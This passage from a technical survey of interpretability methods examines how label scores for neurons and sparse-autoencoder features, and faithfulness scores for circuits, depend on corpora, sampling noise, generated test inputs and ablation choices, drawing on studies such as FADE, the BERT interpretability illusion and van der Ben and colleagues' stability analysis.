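With ρ = 0.6 and u = 0.25, for example, this is 0.18. The 95% confidence interval around −0.1 for 300 neurons runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, which is below even that weakened correlation. Simulation scores thus seem to be of little use for ranking labels that already score above 0.8. The audit included no low-scoring labels, so it did not test whether a label scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.2.

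Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, covered a wider range of scores. They sampled 1,000 neurons at random from one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the top tenth by simulation score with the whole sample. In one test, a language model wrote texts from the labels, and the researchers checked whether those texts activated the neurons. The top tenth did only slightly better on this test, and did worse on purity, which falls when a neuron is strongly active on texts that do not fit its label. These results support the audit's conclusion on a newer model. However, the model that wrote the labels had been trained on labels with high simulation scores, which may have weakened the link between that score and other measures of quality.

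### Testing a feature without its label

Tian and colleagues measured feature sensitivity using activating texts instead of labels, so that errors in the labels would not affect the measure. For each feature, they collected 15 such texts from 2 million tokens, mostly those with the highest activations, and cut each to ten tokens on either side of the active token. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with the traits these texts shared. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

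The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. After filtering, 1,347 features had labels with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (1.7%) on at most a fifth. So a label can predict a feature's activations well on the standard test even if the feature is inactive on most texts like the ones used to explain it.

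Ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature that is active on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of being active on five or fewer of ten. If all 1,347 features were like that, about 44 would have a sensitivity of 0.5 or less by chance. Such a feature has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being active on two or fewer, so noise cannot explain the 23 features that scored that low.

The generated texts might also have missed what the activating texts had in common. To check this, human raters compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real activating texts. The raters also judged 24 real activating texts and 16 texts written for other features, without knowing which texts were which. They called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the activating ones, compared with 83% of the real activating texts, and called only one failed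 text "unrelated". One of the researchers helped rate the texts, but the blinding limits how much that could have affected the result.

However, these figures cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues started with. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating texts in the sample, and features that stayed active on fewer than 90% of their own texts after the texts were shortened. The second filter keeps missing context from lowering a feature's score, but it also favours features with simple, local triggers. In 112 smaller SAEs, it removed about 36% of the features, and the reported average sensitivity rose from 0.83 to 0.98. The share of all well-scored features with low sensitivity may therefore be higher than 6%, although some of the difference would come from the shortened texts.

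### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. It happens when one feature stands for a general concept and another for a special case of it. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a feature for mathematics is inactive on texts about algebra because a feature for algebra is active there.

The penalty on activity in SAE training encourages this. Suppose the network represents an algebra text as m + a, where m and a are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "mathematics" and "algebra". An SAE with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. If the algebra feature instead learns the combined direction (m + a)/√2, it can reconstruct the text by itself at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours the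 combined direction. The mathematics feature is then inactive on algebra, even though every text that activates it is about mathematics. The Arabic feature described earlier fits this pattern, since it is inactive on the prefix "al-" exactly where another Arabic feature is active.

Absorption is hard to detect with ordinary test inputs. If 1% of a corpus is about mathematics and a fifth of that is algebra, a sample of 100 random texts has only about an 18% chance of including an algebra text, so the label "mathematics" will usually look perfect even though its precision is 0.8. The label-free test may miss the gap too, because its generator is instructed to avoid kinds of variation that the activating texts lack, and those texts contain no algebra. A generator working from the label "mathematics" is more likely to write about algebra, so both tests are worth running.

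Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. Absorption could explain this, because a larger dictionary has room for more special cases, but they did not measure how much of the decline it accounts for. Puri and colleagues saw a similar decline in a test that used labels, and suggested that finer-grained features are harder to describe. Because Tian and colleagues found the decline without using labels, this difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

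### Near misses

EleutherAI proposed using neighbouring features to find near misses, which machine learning researchers often call hard negatives. The researcher finds the feature whose direction is most similar to that of the feature under test, then collects texts that activate that neighbour. If those texts contain "stop" in other phrases, a judge who has only the label "the word stop" will wrongly accept them, and the label will lose precision because it is too broad.

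A text chosen as a negative example because it activates a feature with a similar direction may also activate the feature being labeled, in which case it is not a negative example. EleutherAI's version of the method did not fully account for this, and the group put the results in an appendix. Similar directions also do not guarantee similar subject matter. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that about 1% of the features in their SAEs for ten language models mainly serve to reconstruct one dominant direction in the network's activations. Two such features can have similar directions for that reason alone, even if unrelated texts activate them.

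Another option is to ask a language model to write near misses, which are texts that almost contain a concept, but EleutherAI warned that models are not very good at this. Puri and colleagues saw a related problem with asking for texts that avoid a concept, which they compared to telling someone not to think about pink elephants. They instead sampled their negatives at random from a natural corpus. This avoids artificial sentences but has the same weakness as other random negatives.

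Changing one thing in an existing input is more reliable, as with the adjective pairs in Huang and colleagues' audit. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pairs that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly in one image and a striped belly in the other. When the stripes appear, features matched to "striped belly" should become active and those matched to the plain belly should become inactive. A feature that instead responds to a background common in photographs of striped birds will fail, because the background stays the same. In SAEs with larger dictionaries, features matched human annotations better on ordinary images but tended to respond less reliably to the single changes, so a researcher choosing a dictionary size could reach opposite conclusions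 with the two kinds of image.

Many evaluations remove texts that only partly fit the label before scoring. Puri and colleagues have a language model rate each natural text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it fits the label, and discard the texts rated 1. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows the same rule. In one set of about 288,000 ratings by GPT-4o, the rule discarded about 24,800 partly fitting texts and kept only 19,700 clearly fitting ones. One reason to discard the partly fitting texts is that judges are least reliable on them. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o on 45% of these texts, compared with 93% of the texts that did not fit and 79% of those that clearly did. But without them, the score gives little information about where the label's boundary should lie.

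### Generated inputs as a test distribution

Several evaluation tools automatically generate inputs that fit a label. For image networks, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives a neuron's label to a text-to-image model and compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with those on natural control images. One of its two scores, the AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a control image does. This test catches labels that are too broad. For the pets neuron from the first section, the label "animal" would produce images of bears and flamingos, which don't activate the neuron. The label "dog" is too narrow but would still score very well, because every generated dog activates the neuron and few control images show another pet.

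FADE does the same for language models with a score called clarity, which is |2 · AUC − 1|, and adds scores based on natural texts. In one example, a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt" has the label "belt". Sentences generated from the label mostly fail to activate the feature, so clarity is low. The label's scores on natural text are high because the texts that activate the feature contain the word "belt".

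The choice between generated and natural texts can change which kind of unit seems easier to explain. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B with 1,000 SAE features from the same layer. The neurons had higher average clarity on generated texts (0.67 compared with 0.57), but the features had higher average purity on natural texts (0.69 compared with 0.61). A paper that reported only one of these results would be accurate but misleading.

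A generator's tendencies also affect the score, starting with how it interprets the label. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and one of them reads "mentions of pizza and related food items". That label's measured precision depends on whether the generator includes pasta in the test set.

Generators also produce some contexts more often than others. Suppose a neuron is active on days of the week only after "on". If the day follows "on" in 80% of the generated sentences but in only 40% of the corpus sentences about days, the label "days of the week" will have a precision of 0.80 on the generated texts and 0.40 on the corpus. EleutherAI gives the example of a generator that writes "don't stop" but never "won't stop", and so misses part of what the feature responds to, which reweighting cannot fix because the texts are missing.

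Tian and colleagues found that about 30% of their generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and that these texts failed more often than those with a longer lead-in. Eight of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and three of these scores may have been zero only because the texts opened with the target words. The generated texts were also somewhat repetitive. Two texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 28% of the time, compared with 18% for two real activating texts.

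Language and subject matter are also sources of bias. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may treat a feature for a concept in English as a feature for the concept in any language, but mention the language when it isn't English. *CE-Bench* (2025), a test set for SAEs, contains 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories written by GPT-4.1 on 1,000 subjects. The subjects come from more than 117 million Wikidata entries, filtered to exclude obscure, abstract and ambiguous ones. Good results on these stories may not carry over to features for legal doctrines or rare chemicals.

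Kopf and colleagues compared generated and natural images of the same 50 classes in four image networks and found that the generated ones activated the matching output neurons slightly more. This could have inflated every score, but randomly chosen labels had AUCs of 0.47 in one network and 0.44 in another, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Being synthetic was therefore not enough to activate these neurons. The check covered output neurons, whose correct labels are known, and hidden neurons may behave differently. Prompt wording also mattered, because close-up prompts worked well for objects but a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes.

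For text, a researcher can run a similar check by searching a corpus for passages that fit the label and scoring them separately from the generated ones. If the unit is active on most of the natural passages but few of the generated ones, quirks in the generated text are a likely cause. If it is inactive on many of both, the label is probably too broad or the unit fails to respond to some examples of the concept it represents. Optimising an input to make an explanation fail depends less on the kinds of sentences a generator tends to produce, but the resulting input may look nothing like ordinary text.

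## Rescoring labels on other corpora

A label that fits a unit on web pages may not fit it in novels or source code. To find out, a researcher can run the network over a second corpus and score the same label on texts chosen by the same rule. The researcher needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce before treating a gap between the two scores as real.

### One neuron, three labels

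Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a plausible label can depend on the corpus used to find it. The last layer of BERT, Google's language model, computes 768 numbers to represent a whole sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron. They then looked for what a neuron's top-activating sentences had in common. Their roughly 625,000 sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

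On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, including a Johnny Cash song. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most opened with a date and reported an event, such as Everton football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each group of sentences suggests a clear label, but that label fits none of the sentences quoted from the other two corpora.

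To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top-activating sentences for a random direction, meaning a combination of neurons with random weights. The rest contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

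| | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns were just as strong. A clear pattern among a neuron's top-activating inputs is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent that pattern.

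Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, but this average may be based on few neurons. The counts for the separate corpora add up to exactly 25, which suggests that each of the 25 is a set of sentences from one corpus rather than a neuron examined on all four. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions, and another recorded 23 in 40.

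### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's top-activating sentences are the points that lie farthest in one direction. The four corpora occupy largely separate regions of this space, so a simple linear classifier can usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together.

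A two-dimensional example shows why these two facts are enough. Suppose the Quora questions form a cloud around (0, 0), the novels form another around (0, 10), and a neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate. The rightmost questions, near (3, 0), are neighbours and so probably share a topic. The rightmost sentences from the novels, near (3, 10), share a different topic for the same reason. Both groups have an activation of about 3, though they may have nothing else in common. Any other direction would also pick out neighbours at the edge of each cloud, which explains the result for random directions.

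The study distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which sentences about it become more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own. A neuron appears to represent it only if the cluster happens to lie at the edge of the cloud.

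To look for global and dataset-level concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora, so most trends in one corpus did not hold in all the others. But 1.6% is still far more than the 0.06% expected if the trends in each corpus were independent, so BERT does seem to have some global directions.

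The evidence for local concepts comes from comparing the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they had not (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so local clusters may not be the whole explanation. Unusual sentences also contributed, as the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, but removing them did not eliminate the effect.

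A label for a local concept should fail on the first corpus if the researcher samples moderate activations as well as the highest ones, while a label for a dataset-level concept could pass that test and fail only on a second corpus. Comparing activation levels between corpora is also useful, because for 62% of the combinations of a neuron and two corpora, the ten highest activations in one corpus were all weaker than the ten highest in the other.

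### The same features on four corpora

Unlike BERT's neurons, which have a value for every sentence, SAE features are inactive on most texts and might be less prone to this effect. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how far explanation scores for SAE features depend on the corpus and on other choices. They used SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. Both SAEs had learned their features from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The researchers evaluated the explanations on 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, cleaned web pages (C4), Wikipedia and source code from GitHub.

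The study covered simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. To compute purity, a judge model decides which texts fit the label, and the researcher sorts the texts from highest to lowest activation. For each fitting text, the researcher calculates the share of texts up to and including it that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If the fitting texts rank first, second and fourth, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92.

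For each corpus, a language model wrote a new label from a feature's ten top-activating texts, and a judge scored the label on the same corpus. In a separate experiment on the Pile alone, van der Ben and colleagues drew ten texts at random from each feature's 100 most activating texts. They did this five times, with a new label and score for each draw. They measured agreement in two ways.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares differences between features with differences between repeated scores for the same feature:

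ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score when its label is rescored, and close to 0 if two scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for two different features. Van der Ben and colleagues follow a common convention that treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

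Top-k overlap shows whether the same features score best under two conditions. It is the number of features in the top k under both conditions, divided by the number in the top k under at least one. With N features in total, two randomly chosen lists of k would have an overlap of about k/(2N − k). The lift is the observed overlap divided by this value, so it is 1 at chance level.

| Pythia / Apertus | ICC, four corpora | ICC, five draws | Top-ten lift, four corpora | Top-ten lift, five draws |
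|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| Detection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 6.2 / 4.5 |
| Purity | 0.12 / 0.11 | −0.01 / −0.08 | 3.9 / 4.6 | 1.7 / 2.2 |

Every ICC in the table is poor. Rewording a label without changing its meaning still gave an ICC of at least 0.82 for simulation and detection, so the judge's sensitivity to wording can't explain their low ICCs in the table.

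With simulation scores, the top-ten lists from two corpora shared an average of about 0.4 features on Pythia and 0.5 on Apertus, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. With detection scores, they shared about two features on Pythia and four on Apertus. Agreement across corpora was therefore near chance only for simulation scores.

This was hard to see in the average scores. On Pythia, the mean simulation score was 0.705 on the Pile, 0.674 on C4, 0.663 on Wikipedia and 0.567 on code, while mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. From these averages alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the choice of corpus hardly mattered, at least among the three corpora of ordinary prose.

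Some features could not be compared because they never activated on one of the corpora. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, 236 were active on C4, 223 on code and 215 on Wikipedia, but only 190 on all four. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating texts from each corpus, which left 121 features. The comparison omits many of the features most likely to be specific to one kind of text. A feature that is inactive on all 10,000 texts may also just be rare, since at 95% confidence its base rate could be as high as 0.03%. Researchers can't measure the recall of its label on that corpus, but they can still estimate precision if some of the texts fit the label.

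### Why the scores disagree

Some features may really respond to different things in different corpora. One Pythia feature received labels about bacteria and disease on the three prose corpora and a label about computer viruses on code. Its simulation scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. A broader label covering both biological and computer infections might fit all four corpora.

An Apertus feature is harder to interpret. Its labels described headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on code, with simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Van der Ben and colleagues present the feature as an example of stability because the scores are similar. It also looks much like neuron 221, because it has several unrelated labels that each score well on their own corpus. Scoring the Pile label on the Wikipedia texts would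 help settle which interpretation is right, but the experiment scored each label only on the corpus it came from.

Sampling noise is another possible cause. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that domain-specific features cannot explain poor agreement between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text. But the Pile also includes code, scientific papers and legal documents, so the two are less alike than this suggests. The paper supports the argument with a top-ten lift of 0.68 for simulation, but its results give that figure as the Pythia average over all pairs of corpora, not for the Pile and C4 alone.

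The five draws are better evidence of noise because they all came from the Pile. For one Pythia feature, all five labels described algebraic equations in nearly the same words, but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Checking that two labels are similar therefore doesn't replace scoring them more than once.

Small tests probably account for part of this. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one changed judgment moves the score by 0.05. The published simulation prompt specifies one number per text, although the paper describes the score as token-level. If the researchers correlated only 20 such numbers, an uninformative label would often score above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance. Token-level simulation on more text might give considerably more stable scores.

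The draws also differed in a way that chance cannot explain. Mean simulation scores across the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Averages over 239 and 159 features should vary by only a few hundredths, and the two models' scores should not rise and fall together. Something must have affected most features in the same way, perhaps a random seed that selected the same ranks from every feature's list. The ICC counts such a shift as disagreement within features, which is how it can fall below zero. Judging by the published means and spreads, removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so agreement would still be poor.

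A low ICC can also mean that the features have similar true scores. For example, in a test where repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0025), or 0.94, if the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the same test has an ICC of 0.14.

This probably explains much of the result for detection and fuzzing. In the five draws, detection scores averaged about 0.61 and fuzzing scores about 0.53, with a spread across features of only about 0.05. These scores are too close together to rank features reliably, but each may still be accurate enough to show that a label does little better than the chance level of 0.5. The same explanation does not apply to simulation scores, because repeated scores for the same feature varied with a standard deviation of about 0.25 even without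 the shared shift.

### Separating the corpus from the noise

Since a new corpus can change both the label and the test, a researcher should vary them separately. With corpora A and B, this requires four scores:

| | Test texts from A | Test texts from B |
|---|---|---|
| Label written from A | S(E_A; A) | S(E_A; B) |
| Label written from B | S(E_B; A) | S(E_B; B) |

Van der Ben and colleagues scored each label only on its own corpus. If E_A scores well on A and poorly on B while E_B scores well on both, E_B is the better label. If each label scores well only on its own corpus, the unit may have several triggers, or the triggers may have something in common that neither label describes. If both labels score poorly on B, the unit may be harder to describe on that corpus. The activity threshold and the proportion of activating texts should be the same for both corpora, because correlation depends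 on the base rate.

Each of the four scores needs several independent draws. The simulation scores for the algebra feature have a standard deviation of 0.37, so an average of five draws would have a standard error of 0.16, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.23. A gap between corpora would have to exceed about 0.5 before noise became an unlikely explanation. The study's examples of corpus instability include a feature whose simulation score fell from 0.81 on the Pile to 0.44 on Wikipedia. If that feature is as noisy as the algebra feature, five draws per corpus would not be enough to show that a drop of this size was real.

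Differences in averages over many features are easier to detect. With the published spreads and 190 features, the mean simulation score drops by about four standard errors from the Pile to code and by about one from the Pile to C4. Switching to code therefore seems to lower the average score, provided that no shift like the one between draws affected the comparison, but switching to C4 may have no effect.

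If the noise is independent from draw to draw, averaging also makes scores for individual features more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the ICC of an average over m draws, where R is the ICC for one draw:

ICC of the average = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

Detection on Pythia, with R = 0.18, requires five draws to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. Simulation, with the corrected value of 0.12, requires eight and 22 draws. Using more texts in each draw should have a similar effect.

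Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check. The researcher runs the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, and computes the ICC and the top-k lift. They recommend varying the random draw by default because it is easy to repeat and often the least stable factor. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 means comparisons between papers need caution or a common procedure. None of their four metrics reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws or corpora on either model. Passing the check would show only that a score is repeatable, since a label that is too broad can receive the same inflated score every time.

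The ICC threshold is more useful for choosing individual features to inspect or to steer a model with than for comparing the average scores of two SAE architectures. Independent noise largely cancels out in an average over hundreds of features, so shifts that affect every feature at once are a greater concern in that comparison. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, on every metric, the corpus, the draw, the explainer model and the wording together accounted for more variation in scores than SAE architecture did. On Apertus, though, architecture explained 15% of the variation in detection scores, nearly as much as the draws (17%). They call the differences between architectures on Apertus small, but by their reported means and spreads, two architectures differ in detection score by at least half a standard deviation.

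For published scores, the study also proposes a minimum reporting checklist:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | Number of activating texts and the rule for selecting them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model that wrote the labels |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both |

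The checklist omits the judge model, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that it can affect scores. A reader would also need to know where the non-activating texts came from, what threshold made a feature count as active, and how many features dropped out on each corpus.

### Features that the training corpus leaves out

Rescoring can test only the features that an SAE has learned, and these depend on the text used to train it. Kissane and colleagues (2024) give an example in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Other researchers had linked a direction in chat models' activations, called the refusal direction, to the refusal of harmful requests. An SAE trained on the Pile could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. The feature most closely related to refusal was coarse and steered the model less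 effectively than the refusal direction.

Kissane and colleagues then trained another SAE on activations from the same model, using chat data. It reconstructed the refusal direction better, and its refusal features were more useful for steering. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the SAEs. Someone who labeled only the features of the SAE trained on the Pile could get excellent scores for all of them and still have no good label for refusal. A corpus might also be too narrow. A reader asked about this in the discussion of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, and the only answer was a guess that an SAE trained on very few concepts might split them into inconveniently small pieces.

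The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens of web text and compared their features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A strict match required close agreement in both the direction that detects a feature and the direction that writes it back into the reconstruction. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The smaller amount of data does not explain all of the mismatch, because SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also learn different features.

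Label scores did not reflect these differences. Automated interpretability scores sometimes fell as the amount of data grew, and SAEs trained on less data often scored higher than the reference. When Ghosh and colleagues selected training activations for diversity instead of at random, label scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, even though the SAEs tended to reconstruct the network's activations less well. An SAE can therefore have a high average label score while representing the network less accurately.

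Features that correspond loosely across two SAEs can have different labels. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the SAE with 5 million tokens had a label about medical topics, particularly cancer, while its counterpart in the reference SAE had one about mathematical expressions and code. A highly similar pair had almost identical labels about comparative adjectives. A researcher reusing a label from another SAE should check how closely the two features match and rescore the label.

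A feature can also miss information about a concept that is present in the network's activations. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, a model's ability to recognise whether a question can be answered, using Gemma 2 SAEs and varied datasets. Probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on the network's activations, performed better than the SAE features. When an "answerable question" label scores poorly on a new dataset, a probe trained on that dataset can help locate the problem. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, and the problem is in the feature or its label.

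## Choosing the prompts on which a circuit is scored

A circuit is a set of parts of the network, so a researcher can score it without asking a judge whether a written description fits. The score still depends on both the prompts used to test the circuit and the prompts that supply replacement activations for the rest of the network.

### Scoring one prompt

The IOI prompt introduced earlier fills the template "When [A] and [B] went to the store, [B] gave an apple to" with Mary as A and John as B, so the correct next word is "Mary".

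To score a circuit on this prompt, the researcher also writes a counterfactual prompt, a similar sentence without the information that the task depends on. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces the repeated name with a third one. Here, that would give "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave an apple to". Neither Mary nor John now appears twice, so the prompt gives the network little basis for predicting one name over the other.

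Both prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens, because the researcher copies activations from each position in one to the same position in the other. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that normally drops pairs whose tokens do not align. For IOI, this would tend to remove prompts with unusual names, which tokenizers often split into several tokens.

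The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Here the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John". The researcher measures it three times:

1. m(G) is the logit difference of the full network on the original prompt.
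2. m(∅) is the logit difference of the "empty circuit", in which every component has its activation from the counterfactual prompt.
3. m(C) is the logit difference on the original prompt when only the circuit computes normally and everything else has its counterfactual activation.

Faithfulness is then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

If m(G) = 3.0, m(∅) = 0.2 and m(C) = 2.6, then f = (2.6 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86. The circuit recovers 86% of the full network's gain over the empty circuit.

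Some studies leave out the baseline. Miller and colleagues explain that the original IOI study divided m(C) by m(G). Here that gives 0.87, almost the same result. The two formulas differ more when ablation leaves much of the behaviour in place. If the empty circuit reached 1.2 and the circuit 1.5, the simple ratio would be 0.50 but f would be 0.17.

### Scores above 1 and unstable scores

Faithfulness can exceed 1, although researchers often describe it as a share. This happens when parts outside the circuit normally push the output away from the correct answer. If ablating such a part raises m(C) from 2.6 to 3.4 in the first example, f becomes 1.14. A score of 1.14 is no better than 0.86, because the aim is to match the network. Wu and colleagues therefore report "unfaithfulness", |1 − f|, which is 0.14 in both cases.

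Real scores can be much further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, had a faithfulness of 3.48 on one type of sentence that readers tend to misparse at first.

A set of components can score well even when the full network depends little on it. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of attention heads called "Near-zero" had the highest faithfulness on several languages when all other heads in a Llama model were set to zero. Yet removing those heads from the full network did far less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the model had redundant heads or that zeroing the other heads had disabled some that interfered with the task.

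Researchers can detect this by also running the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the resulting score completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A completeness of 0 means that the network without the circuit does no better than the empty circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) includes a similar test on IOI, using models trained further to concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections. Cutting the circuit's connections reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

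Faithfulness becomes unstable when the empty circuit does nearly as well as the full network. Suppose m(G) = 1.0 and m(∅) = 0.9. Circuits with logit differences of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.15 then have scores of −1, 0.5 and 2.5. In general, an error of δ in m(C) changes f by

δ / (m(G) − m(∅)).

An error of 0.1 changes f by about 0.04 in the first example and by 1 in this one. The gap may be small because the full network's logit for "Mary" is only slightly higher than for the alternative, or because the replacement activations still contain information about the answer. If the empty circuit has a higher logit difference than the full network, the denominator is negative and circuits with lower logit differences get higher scores.

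Seth and colleagues' library marks the score as invalid in both situations. Before looking for a circuit, it also checks whether the model answers enough prompts correctly and has a large enough logit difference. These checks make the scores more stable, but the conclusions apply only to datasets that the model handles reasonably well.

### Two distributions to choose

Faithfulness thus depends on a distribution P of scored prompts and a distribution R of replacement prompts, so its full notation would be f(C; P, R). For the sentence about Mary and John, there are at least three reasonable counterfactuals, and each gives the circuit a different job:

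| Counterfactual prompt | Information left outside the circuit | What the circuit has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave an apple to" | The form of the sentence and both names | Which name occurs twice |
| "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave an apple to" | The form of the sentence | The two names, and which occurs twice |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | The form of the sentence, both names and a cue for the wrong answer | Enough evidence for "Mary" to outweigh the wrong cue |

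A circuit that detects the repeated name but does not carry the names themselves might pass with the first counterfactual and fail with the second. The third also changes the scale, because the empty circuit gives "John" the higher logit, so m(∅) may be about −3 instead of 0. If m(G) is 3, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 would have a faithfulness of 0.50 with the first counterfactual and 0.75 with the third.

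For mean ablation, the researcher has to choose a set of prompts over which to average activations. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses a large set of arithmetic problems that does not overlap with the test set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* averages over the same dataset it uses to measure faithfulness. This is convenient, but it can leave information about the answer in the activations outside the circuit. If "Mary" were the answer to most IOI prompts in the dataset, the average activations could favour "Mary".

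The researcher also has to decide whether to average each token position separately. The arithmetic study does, which preserves information typical of a position, such as that the second word of an IOI prompt is a name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averages over all positions together, so the replacement for a name also reflects words like "store" and "to". Both methods count as mean ablation, but averaging over all positions removes more information.

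### How much the ablation matters

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
- what to use as replacement activations
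- whether to replace them at every token or only at some
- whether to disrupt a run on the original prompt or restore a run on the counterfactual one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

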